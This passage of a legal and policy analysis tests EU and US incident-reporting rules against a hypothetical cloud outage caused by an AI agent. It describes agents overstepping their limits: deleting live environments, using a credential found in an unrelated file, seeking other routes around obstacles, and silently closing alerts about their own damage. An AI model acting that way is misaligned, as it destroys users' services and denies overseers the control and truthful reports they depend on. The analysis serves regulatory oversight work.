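The result then depends on the root cause, which the provider can accurately describe in more than one way. The table shows how some possible descriptions would affect the result.

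| Cause of the first outage | Cause of the second outage | Same apparent root cause? | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deleted a live environment | An AI agent deleted a live environment | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's role allowed deletion | The same role, still uncorrected | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's role allowed deletion | A different account allowed deletion | Arguable | Arguable |
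| The storage fault the agent was clearing | A network fault the agent was clearing | No | No |

The two outages share a cause if the agent is identified as the cause, but if a permission setting is identified instead, they share a cause only if the same setting was involved both times. A responsible provider would have corrected the faulty role after the first outage, so the second would have to involve a different permission. Because of that correction, the second outage would look like a new problem if the cause is described as a permission setting.

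This works poorly for agents, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another way around it. The agent at PocketOS found a token in a file unrelated to its task. If an agent deletes live systems through a different permission each time, a list of faulty permissions will never show a repeated cause, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

"AI agent" can also be too broad a description. A large provider may run many agents that use different models and do unrelated work. Grouping all their failures would be like grouping every outage in which an engineer made a mistake. It would be more useful to say that the provider let agents delete live systems without an independent check, which covers both example outages and identifies something the provider can fix.

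The regulation's preamble gives some support for a description at this level. It treats recurring incidents as a possible sign of significant weaknesses in how a company manages risk, and such weaknesses are usually broader than one setting. The word "apparent" also suggests that the provider does not need proof of the root cause. ENISA's *Implementing Regulation*, a one-page summary of the rules, omits that word and refers only to the same root cause, which makes the condition sound stricter than it is.

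The provider makes this judgement itself and has a reason to prefer the description that avoids a report. The directive limits this somewhat, because an essential entity commits a serious infringement if it fails to notify a significant incident or gives grossly inaccurate information. But if the outage required both the agent's decision and the permission, a description that names only the permission is incomplete rather than false, so an authority would find it hard to punish.

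Reporting under this rule can also be slow. Providers must check for recurring incidents every quarter, so nearly three months could pass after the second outage before anyone compares it with the first. ENISA's *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) tells companies to identify recurring incidents through root cause analysis and accepts that this may take longer when the cause is hard to determine early on.

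By then some of the logs may have expired, because the regulation lets providers decide how long to keep them. Where appropriate, the logs must record what administrative accounts did, so they should include the delete command. The regulation does not specifically require providers to keep an agent's instructions or its model's written reasoning.

### Scheduled maintenance

Providers do not have to report scheduled interruptions or the "planned consequences" of scheduled maintenance. This exclusion clearly does not apply in the example, because the agent was responding to a fault and nobody had scheduled the work.

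The case would be harder to decide if the agent had been working during a maintenance window that the provider had announced. Agents often write a plan before they act, and this one's plan might have included deleting and rebuilding the environment. The provider could then argue that the outage was a planned consequence, particularly if an engineer had approved the plan.

That argument looks weak, because a plan that an agent drew up minutes earlier is not a schedule, and the exclusion covers only downtime that follows the scheduled operation. A sensible test is whether the provider knew about the interruption early enough to warn customers, as the European Commission encourages providers to do for downtime due to security patches. If the provider had announced two hours of downtime and the agent's deletion stretched it to 13, the extra 11 hours would count as an incident.

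### Suspected malice

A "successful, suspectedly malicious and unauthorised access" is significant if it could cause severe operational disruption, even if it has not yet affected any users. An agent that exceeds its permission might seem to fit this description, because it has entered a system or used a power without anyone intending it to, and it can do as much damage as an intruder.

In the example, the provider had issued the agent's credentials, so the access was authorised even if the deletion was not. The PocketOS case comes closer to unauthorised access, because nobody had given the agent that token for its task, but the agent was still not malicious in the ordinary sense of the word. The Commission illustrates the category with an attacker who enters a company's systems to disrupt them later. The regulation does not define "malicious", but it would be a stretch to apply the category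 to an agent that was trying to finish a routine job. The answer would be different if an outsider had planted instructions for the agent to read, since the agent would then be carrying out an attack.

However, the provider only has to suspect malice. An engineer who sees a colleague's account delete a live environment in the middle of the night has good reason to suspect an intruder. The test for compromised data then becomes relevant too, because it has no minimum number of users when the provider suspects malice. The provider might therefore have to treat the first outage as reportable until someone checked the agent's log and ruled out an attack.

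Poorer records can lead to more reporting. A provider whose agents share accounts with engineers needs longer to rule out an attack and may have to report the outage in the meantime, while one that gives each agent its own credentials may never have to report it.

### When the deadlines start

The deadlines run from when the provider becomes "aware" of a significant incident. The European Commission defines this as having a reasonable degree of certainty, after an initial assessment, that one has occurred. The provider must make that assessment promptly once it detects something suspicious or hears about it from a customer, a journalist or anyone else.

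Suppose the first outage had affected 6% of users. The agent deletes the environment at 3 a.m., customers complain at 3:20, and at 5:30 an engineer confirms that about 24,000 users have been without normal service since 3:00. The duration of the outage counts from 3:00, but the reporting deadlines start at 5:30, even if the engineer does not yet know that an agent was responsible.

How the rules apply is less clear when agents also do the monitoring. An agent might record at 3:01 that it had deleted a live system, or that thousands of databases had stopped responding, without alerting anyone. The provider's systems would then hold all the facts needed for the assessment, but no employee would know them. The regulation refers to what the "entity" has detected and does not distinguish between its staff and its software.

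A reasonable reading is that the agent's detection starts the duty to assess the event promptly, and that the provider becomes aware when it completes the assessment. If the agent detected the outage at 3 a.m. but wrongly closed the alert, and staff discovered the outage at 9 a.m., the provider could say it became aware only then, but it would have to explain why its assessment took six hours. An authority might reasonably reply that the provider had chosen to leave the assessment to an agent.

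### What the provider must say about the cause

Article 23 of NIS2 sets out the required reports and what each must contain. They go to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another authority, separately from any notice to customers.

| Report | Deadline | What it must say about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the company suspects unlawful or malicious acts |
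| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | Any update to that answer, and technical traces of an attack if available |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | The type of threat or root cause that is likely to have triggered the incident |

The first two reports must also cover any cross-border impact, and the second adds an initial assessment of severity. The authority can ask for status updates in between. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead and submits the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

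The early questions about cause concern only attacks. For an outage like the example, a provider could answer "no" at 24 hours, confirm that answer at 72 hours and not mention an agent until the final report, almost five weeks after it became aware of the outage. That is probably soon enough to learn lessons but too late to warn other companies.

The early warning does bring help. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours where possible, and must advise the company on limiting the damage if the company asks.

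Even the final report has no question about AI, so a provider could leave the agent out. Industry groups have objected to demands for more certainty about causes. *Optimising NIS2 risk management and reporting compliance* (2024), a response to the draft regulation from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that a company may not always be able to identify a root cause. The final regulation requires internal reviews to identify one "where possible", and the directive requires only the likely cause.

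That objection is reasonable, as the continuing dispute over the FAA's network failure shows. But it is usually easier to determine whether an agent issued the command than to find the root cause, and a provider with adequate logs could do so within days. The *Technical Implementation Guidance* already advises companies to identify contributing factors as well as the root cause in their internal reviews, and an agent's action would fit among those factors.

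The directive lets the Commission specify what information a notification contains, so the Commission could add the question without reopening it. Authorities could then count the agent-caused outages that companies report. National authorities already send ENISA anonymised summaries every three months. The filing route may also change. EU governments agreed in October 2026 to seek national entry points instead of a planned single EU portal, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

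A provider that decides it has no duty to report an outage can still report it voluntarily. Voluntary reporting is also the only route for near misses. A voluntary report cannot create obligations the provider would not otherwise have had, but authorities may deal with mandatory reports first. The authority would learn of the first example outage this way only if the provider chose to report it.

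### Sectors with national thresholds

The Commission's numbers apply only to the digital services it lists. Energy companies, hospitals, railways and telecom operators follow the directive's general test as their own country applies it. ENISA's *Incident Reporting* warns that member states may set specific details, which can vary.

Suppose a mobile phone company's maintenance agent deletes the configuration of part of the network, and 4% of subscribers lose service for 13 hours. No EU-wide 5% threshold exempts the company from reporting, so it has to decide whether the disruption was "severe" under national law. Thirteen hours without phone service, possibly including emergency calls, could well qualify.

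Telecom companies are also regulated by each country where they provide services, unlike cloud providers, which are regulated by one. If the agent's mistake affected subscribers in three countries, the company might have to apply three sets of rules to the same event.

National law can matter for cloud providers too. The directive sets a minimum. The European Commission presents its list of criteria as complete but leaves member states free to require a higher level of cybersecurity. The provider in the example would therefore have to check its home country's law before concluding that it need not report an outage involving 4% of users and EUR 300,000.

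## Testing the outage against the EU's rules for financial firms (DORA)

The bank in the example has to report the outage, even though its cloud provider probably does not. Banks are subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 and replaces NIS2's reporting rules for them. DORA is a regulation, so it binds firms directly and sets the same thresholds in every member state.

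The text of DORA on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 20 types of "financial entity", including banks, payment firms, insurers, trading venues and crypto-asset companies. The law also covers their IT suppliers but doesn't define them as financial entities, so the duty to report falls on the bank.

DORA defines an incident as an event the firm did not plan that compromises the security of networks and IT systems and harms data or services. As under NIS2, the definition does not depend on the cause. The bank also could not avoid reporting by arguing that only its supplier's systems had failed. For banks and payment firms, DORA extends the reporting duty to payment incidents "whether ICT-related or not" (ICT stands for information and communication technology).

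### What makes an incident major

Firms have to report only "major" incidents, for which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets two conditions. The incident must have affected a critical service, such as a financial service that needs official authorisation or an IT service that supports a critical function. It must also meet at least two of six thresholds, although malicious, unauthorised access that may lead to data losses satisfies this second condition by itself.

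| Criterion | Threshold (any one item is enough) | The bank in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; any client or counterpart important to the firm's business or to the market | Met: 12%, or 180,000 clients |
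| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely breach of regulatory requirements; a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business | Probably met |
| Duration and downtime | More than 24 hours in total; more than 2 hours' downtime of an IT service that supports a critical function | Met: 2.5 hours |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states | Unknown |
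| Data losses | Damage to data, or loss of access to it, that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements | Arguably met |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses above EUR 100,000 | Unknown |

Payments need authorisation, so the bank meets the first condition for reporting. It also meets two thresholds, for clients and for downtime, so it must report the outage. Its 180,000 clients exceed both the percentage limit and the absolute limit, but these count only once because they belong to the same criterion.

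The bank's result is probably less sensitive to small changes than the provider's, which depended on a shortfall of 4,000 users. If the bank had restored payments half an hour sooner, it would have stayed within the downtime limit but probably still have had to report, because an outage that stops 180,000 people from paying will draw complaints and press coverage. (A few negative comments on social networks do not count as media coverage.) The cost threshold is also low for a bank of this size, and compensation of 56 cents for each affected client would exceed it. Staff time and lost revenue also count towards the threshold, and the bank may not subtract any money it recovers from the provider.

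The provider and the bank get different results partly because each counts its own customers. The same deletion disrupted 4% of the provider's users and 12% of the bank's clients. An incident must meet two thresholds under DORA and only one under NIS2, but a large bank easily reaches DORA's thresholds when a service used by the public fails.

Failures inside the bank are more likely to stay below DORA's reporting thresholds. Suppose the bank's own agent disables the system that staff use to process loan applications. The system is down for five hours, 5% of loan clients wait longer for an answer, and the repair costs EUR 20,000. If loan processing is a critical function, the incident meets the downtime threshold but perhaps no other, in which case the bank need not report it. DORA still requires the bank to record every IT incident internally, so a supervisor could ask to see the entry later.

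Corruption of account records by an agent can count towards the threshold for data losses even if the agent used valid credentials. Under the Commission's definition, data loses its integrity when a "non-authorised modification" makes it inaccurate or incomplete. A bank might argue that the modification was authorised because the agent had permission to edit the records, but that permission did not extend to making them wrong. The example does not depend on this point, because loss of access to data counts whether or not anyone authorised the change.

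The shortcut for malicious access would rarely apply to an agent that is only trying to finish a task. It is also narrower than the NIS2 test, because DORA's wording requires the access to be malicious, while under NIS2 suspicion is enough.

### The deadlines

The time limits come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025).

| Report | Deadline | What it must say about the cause |
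|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after it becomes aware of the incident | Possible causes, in general terms, and the name of any other company where the incident originated |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification | The type of incident, such as a system failure or an external event |
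| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | The root causes and the sequence of events |

Suppose payments fail at 9:00 on a Monday and the bank notices at 9:05. Downtime passes two hours at 11:00, payments return at 11:30, and the bank classifies the incident as major at noon. It must send the initial notification by 4 p.m. If it waits until then, the intermediate report is due by 4 p.m. on Thursday and the final report a month after that.

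When a reporting deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, many firms are allowed to wait until noon on the next working day, but banks can do this only for the final report. A bank must therefore give notice of an agent's mistake as quickly on a weekend as on a weekday.

The 24-hour limit is less strict than it looks, because a firm that classifies an incident as major only after 24 hours has four hours from then to report it. The European Commission sets no separate deadline for the classification. This allows for outages whose scale becomes clear gradually, but it also gives some protection to a firm that counts its affected clients slowly.

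DORA requires information about the cause sooner than NIS2, under which the only causes covered in the first two reports are attacks. If the bank's own agent had deleted the payment database, and the bank knew this by the afternoon, the agent would belong in the initial notification as a possible cause. In the example, the agent belongs to the provider, so the bank may know only that its database stopped responding. It can report no more about the cause than the provider tells it.

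The financial supervisor must send details of a bank's report to the European Central Bank (ECB) and the relevant European Supervisory Authority (ESA), one of three EU agencies that cover banking, insurance and securities markets. It must also inform the authorities that handle NIS2 reports when the details are relevant to their work. Those authorities could therefore learn about the cloud outage from the bank's report, even though the provider had no duty to tell them.

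### Where the form puts an agent

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the form that all firms use. In the final report, the firm chooses one or more root causes from five broad categories, then one or more detailed causes within them.

| Broad category | Detailed causes |
|---|---|
| Malicious actions | Deliberate internal actions; deliberate physical damage, manipulation or theft; fraud |
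| Process failure | Monitoring and control; roles and responsibilities; IT risk management; IT operations and security operations; project management; policies and documentation; acquiring, developing or maintaining systems; other |
| System failure or malfunction | Hardware capacity, maintenance or age; software compatibility or configuration; software performance; network configuration; physical damage; other |
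| Human error | Omission; mistake; skills and knowledge; inadequate resources; miscommunication; other |
| External event | Natural disasters; third-party failures; other |

Some process failures have a third level of detail, with options such as identity and access management, logging, change management, and backup and restore. No option at any level mentions AI.

In the example, the bank would choose the category "external event: third-party failures". That is accurate, but the bank would also choose it if a fire had destroyed the provider's data centre. The supervisor would learn the provider's name and could see whether other banks had named the same company that day. It could not tell from the category that an agent was involved, so it would have no reason to warn banks running similar agents of their own.

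If the bank's own agent had deleted the database, the bank could honestly file the outage under any of several categories. It could choose change management if nobody had reviewed the deletion, identity and access management if the agent's permissions were too broad, or software configuration if it regarded the agent as a badly configured program. It could also choose "human error: mistake", as Amazon in effect did with Kiro. Two banks with identical outages could therefore file them in different categories.

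The form avoids part of the problem because it accepts several causes for one incident. A bank could record both the faulty permissions and the agent's decision, entering the decision as "system failure: other" with an explanation. The bank must also describe "all underlying reasons and primary factors" in its own words, and the European Commission requires the report to be complete and accurate. A bank that knew its agent had issued the delete command but left this out would struggle to defend its report as complete.

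If banks described their outages in full, the supervisor would learn which ones involved AI agents but would find them hard to count. One bank might write "AI agent", another "automated remediation tool" and a third the name of a product, each in its own language. A supervisor could search the descriptions, which modern language models make easy, but the search would miss any agent that a bank had not thought worth mentioning. Asking banks directly whether an agent was involved would avoid this problem.

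DORA has no obvious way to report near misses. If an engineer stops an agent just before it deletes a live database, no harm has occurred, so there is no incident to report. Firms can voluntarily report "significant cyber threats", but the form covers exploitable vulnerabilities and traces of malicious activity. A bank could perhaps adapt it to describe a badly behaved agent.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, includes a single EU portal for NIS2 reports that would also take DORA reports. Member states want to replace the portal with national entry points. According to *Digital Omnibus package*, a summary of the proposal by the law firm Bird & Bird, firms would start using the portal 18 to 24 months after the new rules enter into force, and the Commission could write new reporting templates. That would be a convenient time to add a question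 about agents. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states were due to begin talks on the package with the European Parliament and the Commission in October 2026.

### Repeated outages

Like NIS2, DORA treats small incidents as one reportable incident if they recur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and are serious enough together. Firms must check for them every month, rather than every quarter as under NIS2. The rule exempts microenterprises and some other, mostly small, firms.

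A larger difference is that NIS2 combines only the incidents' financial losses, while DORA applies all its criteria to them collectively. Suppose a bank has two outages four months apart, each of which stops 90,000 of its 1.5 million clients from paying for 90 minutes, with little publicity or cost. Neither outage is major alone, but together they affect 180,000 clients for three hours, which exceeds two of DORA's thresholds.

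The European Commission does not explain how to do this addition. If the same 90,000 people lost service both times, the bank could argue that only 6% of its clients were affected. Counting them twice seems closer to the rule's purpose of revealing weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents, but the wording does not settle the matter.

In the main example, the rule adds no reporting duty for the bank, because it covers only incidents that are not major individually and the bank's first outage was major. If the provider's second outage cut off some of the bank's clients for an hour, the bank would assess that incident separately and might not have to report it, even if the same agent had caused both outages.

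The phrase "same apparent root cause" is as hard to apply to agents under DORA as under NIS2, but the instructions to DORA's form help somewhat. Firms must compare specific causes, not broad categories, so two incidents do not match merely because both were third-party failures. This prevents absurd groupings, but it also favours narrow descriptions that can hide an agent's repeated behaviour. Elsewhere the instructions, and the preamble to the thresholds, refer to a "similar" root cause, which leaves room for a broader comparison.

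If a bank's supplier describes one outage as a configuration error and the next as a storage fault, the bank cannot know that an agent deleted a live environment both times.

### The incidents of 2025

Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Banks accounted for more than 60% of these incidents and payment firms for another 16%. Most were classified as major on the same two criteria as the example outage, which were downtime and the clients or transactions affected. The bank's 180,000 clients would make the outage one of the larger cases, since almost 60% of incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any.

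| Root cause | Share of major incidents |
|---|---|
| System failure or malfunction | 50% |
| External event | 32% |
| Process failure | 19% |
| Human error | 12% |

These shares add up to more than 100% because firms could choose several causes. About 29% of incidents came from a failure at another company, and the outage in the example would be counted among these. Firms classed only 10% of incidents as related to cybersecurity.

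Nobody can calculate from these figures how many outages agents caused. The number could be zero or several hundred, because an agent's action could fall into any of the four categories in the table. The figures could also count one agent-caused outage many times, because each affected firm files its own report. The ESAs note that a single failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports. If an agent at one cloud provider stopped payments at 40 banks, the statistics could show 40 third-party failures without recording the agent's role.

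The data has other weaknesses, some of them typical of a first year. The ESAs left out about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified because they had not received a final report by 5 February 2026. Almost 40% of incidents had no reported cost, which the ESAs suspect is partly because firms did not count staff time. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. A new field for agents would probably need clear instructions and a few years of reporting before its totals were useful.

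The ESAs must publish such a report every year. The first appeared in June 2026, so on a similar timetable the figures for 2026 would be published in mid-2027. They will matter more for this question because agents became much more capable during 2026, but the present form will not separate outages caused by agents from the rest.

When the ESAs (2026) presented the 2025 figures, they mentioned AI only as a reason to strengthen cybersecurity, warning that firms must keep pace with "highly capable AI-driven tools". Some supervisors are also worried about agents that act without an attacker. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six unnamed people on regulators' efforts to contain AI risks, some of whom raised the possibility that rogue agents could undermine financial stability. US regulators have been asking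 banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, while the ECB and the Bank of England have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to Anand and colleagues. Better recovery plans would help after an outage like the example, whatever its cause, but the US regulators' question about control is closer to what DORA's form omits.

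## Testing the outage against United States rules

The United States has no single counterpart to NIS2. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) counts more than three dozen federal duties to report cyber incidents, most of them aimed at organisations that share a characteristic, such as their industry or the kind of data they hold. CIRCIA, the law the document would implement, is much broader, but it probably will not cover the example outage, because its definition of an incident includes only events that occur "without lawful authority". The rules for banks, phone companies and stock exchanges have no such condition, but they do not apply to a cloud provider.

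Suppose the outage happened in the United States with the same numbers, but in dollars instead of euros. Suppose also that the cloud provider and the bank are both large companies listed on a US exchange.

### CIRCIA is not yet in force

CIRCIA became law in March 2022. It requires companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

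CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. The target slipped to May 2026, and officials indicated they would adjust the rule after industry backlash, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. In February 2026, the agency asked for more advice on the rule's scope and burdens and announced town hall meetings for March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency to Hold Town Halls On Data Breach Reporting Changes* (2026). A funding lapse at the Department of Homeland Security delayed the meetings, and CISA held more in June, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

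Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the White House has cleared many such rules within a few weeks, but that the draft text is not public. Any test of the example therefore has to use the statute and the 2024 proposal.

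For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and on 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form for these reports. Mascellino reports that the form includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. An agent that deletes a live system by mistake fits none of these well. "Insider threat" comes closest, but security teams normally use the term for people.

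### Coverage and size

CIRCIA applies to companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Under the 2024 proposal, these companies would have to report if they are too large to count as a small business in their industry, or if they meet a sector-specific criterion. Those criteria cover most banks, phone and internet companies, hospitals with at least 100 beds, and suppliers of IT services to the federal government. The cloud provider and the bank would both be covered. A few organisations that run the core of the domain name system would be exempt.

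An incident is substantial if it leads to any one of four results:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services;
- unauthorised access that came through a compromised cloud provider, another outside IT supplier or the supply chain.

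CISA expects companies to weigh the type, volume, impact and duration of the loss, and sets no minimum number of users or hours. In its examples, an attack that keeps customers out of a service for an extended period would probably qualify, but the short-term loss of one business system would not.

The provider's outage looks substantial under this test. It lasted 13 hours, and although only 4% of users lost normal service, this test, unlike NIS2, has no percentage threshold that would exempt the provider. The bank's case is less clear because payments returned after two and a half hours, but it is hard to call the disruption minor when 180,000 people could not pay.

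Under CIRCIA, the harm must have happened. The law excludes events that put a system in imminent danger without damaging it, so near misses are not reportable. A provider would also not have to report a loss that its outage could have caused but did not, though it might have to under NIS2.

### The meaning of "without lawful authority"

The size of the outage matters only if the event is a "cyber incident." The proposal defines this as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," a system or the information on it. The phrase comes from the statute, so CISA can explain it in the final rule but cannot remove it.

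The proposal defines a substantial incident to include any cyber incident "regardless of cause", but that phrase applies only to events that are already cyber incidents, and so already lack lawful authority. It does not create a duty to report based on effects alone. CISA uses it to make clear that the method of attack is irrelevant and that a break-in at a supplier counts. The agency says explicitly that a company that knows for certain what caused an incident must report it only if someone acted without lawful authority.

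Whether an agent's mistake meets this condition depends on what the authority has to cover. If it has to cover only the agent's access to the system, the outage would not be a cyber incident, however bad the decision to delete. The agent had lawful access because the provider owns the system, gave the agent its credentials and asked it to clear a fault.

The law's purpose supports this view. Congress acted after attacks such as the SolarWinds breach, in which intruders tampered with software updates, and wanted the government to learn of such campaigns early. The proposed report includes questions about exploited vulnerabilities, malicious software, the attacker's techniques and the identity of whoever was responsible, so a provider describing its own agent's mistake would leave much of it blank.

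CIRCIA also excludes any incident that an entity causes "in good faith" in response to a specific request by the system's owner or operator. CISA's illustration is a contractor who misconfigures a device while working within the terms of a contract and causes an outage. The example outage is very similar, but an agent takes the contractor's place, and software is not an "entity". The vendor is the entity if an outside vendor runs the agent. If the provider runs its own agent, as in the example, it would have to argue that it was responding to its own request, or rely on the agent's lawful access instead.

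CISA describes a cloud provider that authorises a security test on its own systems and accidentally takes down software its customers need. Neither the provider nor the customers would have to report, because the owner of the system had asked for the test. By the same reasoning, if the exclusion covers the agent's deletion for the provider, it also covers it for the bank.

Alternatively, the authority might have to cover the damaging act itself, and the provider authorised a repair, not a deletion. This reading fits the wording, since "without lawful authority" directly follows "jeopardizes" and could describe how the harm came about. It also gives the good-faith exclusion a purpose. If valid access were always enough, the contractor in CISA's illustration would never have caused a cyber incident, and Congress would hardly have needed to exclude the case. On this reading, the exclusion protects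 people and companies that stay within what the owner asked for, but not an agent that goes beyond its task.

The access reading is stronger for the example outage, because nobody authorised the contractor's misconfiguration either, and CISA still treats that outage as excluded. If the damaging act itself needed authority, an engineer's mistyped command could also be a cyber incident if it caused a large enough outage, and nothing in the proposal suggests that CISA wants those reports. But these passages of the 2024 proposal don't discuss agents, and CISA could settle the question in the final rule by adding an illustration about them.

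### An agent that exceeds its permission

The answer becomes less certain as the agent moves further from what its operator allowed.

| What the agent does | Likely result under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|
| Deletes the environment with its own credentials while clearing a fault | Not reportable |
| Does the same after an explicit instruction never to delete anything | Probably not reportable |
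| Uses a credential that nobody gave it for the task | Arguably reportable |
| Deletes the environment because an outsider planted instructions for it | Reportable |
| Wipes servers to contain a real intrusion, and causes an outage | Reportable |

An explicit instruction makes the deletion a clear breach of the operator's rules, but probably not a breach of *lawful* authority. The Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police sergeant who searched a database for an improper purpose had not broken the federal computer crime law, because he was entitled to use the database. The decision does not control CIRCIA, because it interpreted a criminal law with different wording, but it suggests that a court would ask which systems the agent could enter and give less weight to what the operator had told it to do there.

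The same approach supports reporting an outage when the agent used a credential meant for something else, as the agent at PocketOS did. CISA discusses a gap in access controls that gives an unauthorised employee administrative access to a system. That access could be a substantial incident if it caused enough harm, even though the employee works for the company and no supplier was involved. An agent that finds a powerful token in an unrelated file is in much the same position. The company could reply that it controlled the token, the data and the agent, so no one's lawful rights were infringed.

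An outage that an agent causes while responding to an outside attack would be reportable even if the agent was trying to protect the system. If a company shuts down its own systems to contain a ransomware attack, CISA would still require a report, because the shutdown would not have happened without the attack. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that overreacts to an intruder and wipes healthy servers. CIRCIA would therefore cover an outage that an attacker started and an agent enlarged, but probably not an equally large one that an agent caused alone.

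### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

Under CISA's proposal, an incident of unknown cause is reportable if the company reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority. CISA argues that waiting for proof of the cause would defeat the purpose of early warning.

As under NIS2, an engineer who finds that a colleague's account has deleted a live environment can reasonably suspect an intruder, so the 72 hours may start then. If the provider uses the agent's activity log to trace the deletion to the agent within that time, it probably has nothing to report. Without such a log, it might still suspect an intruder three days later and would have to report.

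CISA would then hear about agent-caused outages mainly from companies that could not quickly identify them. These companies would have to send supplementary reports when they obtained substantial new information, until they told CISA that the incident was over, but CISA might still never learn the cause. They would also have to preserve records of each reported incident, which would help investigators compare outages that happened months apart. CIRCIA would not require this of a provider that found the cause within a few hours.

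Reports would be exempt from public disclosure requests and would give the company some protection from liability. If a company failed to report, CISA could demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Attorney General to enforce it in court. Knowingly making a false statement in a report could be a crime.

### The 36-hour rule for banks

The three main federal bank regulators (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) adopted a joint notification rule in November 2021. Unlike CIRCIA, the rule is already in force, and its definition of an incident does not depend on whether the act that caused it was authorized. The rule defines a computer-security incident as any occurrence that causes actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data. The regulators explained that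 the cause can be an attack, a hardware or software failure, or a mistake by staff. One of their examples is a failed system upgrade that locks out customers and employees.

A bank must notify its regulator if such an incident has materially disrupted any of the following, or is reasonably likely to:

- its ability to serve a material portion of its customers;
- a business line whose failure would cost it material revenue, profit or value;
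- operations whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability.

The notice is due as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after the bank determines that an incident meets this test.

For the bank in the example, the result depends on whether 12% of clients is a "material portion" and whether 2.5 hours is a material disruption. The rule gives no numbers. The regulators' illustrations include an attack that blocks access to accounts for an extended time, such as more than four hours, which suggests this outage might be too short. They also include a widespread outage at the supplier of a bank's core platform with no known recovery time. The bank was in that position at 10 a.m., when payments had been down for an hour and nobody could say when they would return. A cautious bank would notify, but a bank that waited until payments were working again could reasonably decide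 it had no duty to do so.

DORA's numerical thresholds leave much less room for argument. The US regulators also aimed at rarer events, expecting about 150 notices a year. The EU's financial firms, a wider group, reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025.

The American notice is also much thinner. A bank can give it by email or telephone, and the rule prescribes no form and no final report. Supervisors can ask for more, and they keep what they receive confidential. But a bank could comply without mentioning an agent, and the regulators would have no standard field from which to count such outages. (Suppliers have a separate duty to notify their bank customers.)

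### Outage reports from phone companies

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposes the most purely effect-based reporting duty of the group. Its outage rules cover all kinds of phone companies, including wireless, satellite and internet-based providers. They define an outage as a significant degradation in users' ability to establish and maintain communications because of a failure in a provider's network. The definition applies whether an intruder, construction damage or an AI agent caused the failure.

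Under the main threshold, which dates from 2004, an outage is reportable if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users multiplied by the minutes they lose. An outage affecting 30,000 users reaches the threshold after 30 minutes. Separate triggers apply to failures that affect 911 calls.

The rules do not apply to a cloud database, but applying this threshold to the example's numbers shows how much it differs from the EU's test for cloud services. If a phone company's agent cut off 16,000 users, the outage would become reportable after 57 minutes. After 13 hours it would have reached almost 12.5 million user-minutes, nearly 14 times the threshold. Under the EU test, an outage affecting the same 16,000 users would never become reportable, however long it lasted. The FCC's method gives more weight to long outages, and a large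 company cannot avoid reporting just because the affected users are a small share of its customers.

Most phone companies must send a first notice within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within 30 days. Internet-based phone services have up to 24 hours for the first notice, or four hours if the outage affects 911. The FCC presumes the reports are confidential, but it shares them with the Department of Homeland Security and some other federal and state agencies.

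The final report must address the root cause, and a phone company could describe an agent's mistake in as many ways as a bank can on DORA's form. But the FCC would at least know that the outage happened.

### Stock exchanges under Regulation SCI

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) is a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets. It covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies, larger alternative trading venues and a few other institutions critical to the market. These firms must report systems disruptions, systems intrusions and failures of a system to comply with the law. A disruption is an event that interrupts or significantly degrades a system's normal operation, whatever its cause.

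The firm must notify the SEC immediately once responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that an event has occurred, and must follow up in writing within 24 hours. It must also inform affected market participants. The SEC treats the filings as confidential. The firm reports disruptions with little or no impact in a quarterly summary instead, so the SEC learns of small failures that most regulators never hear about.

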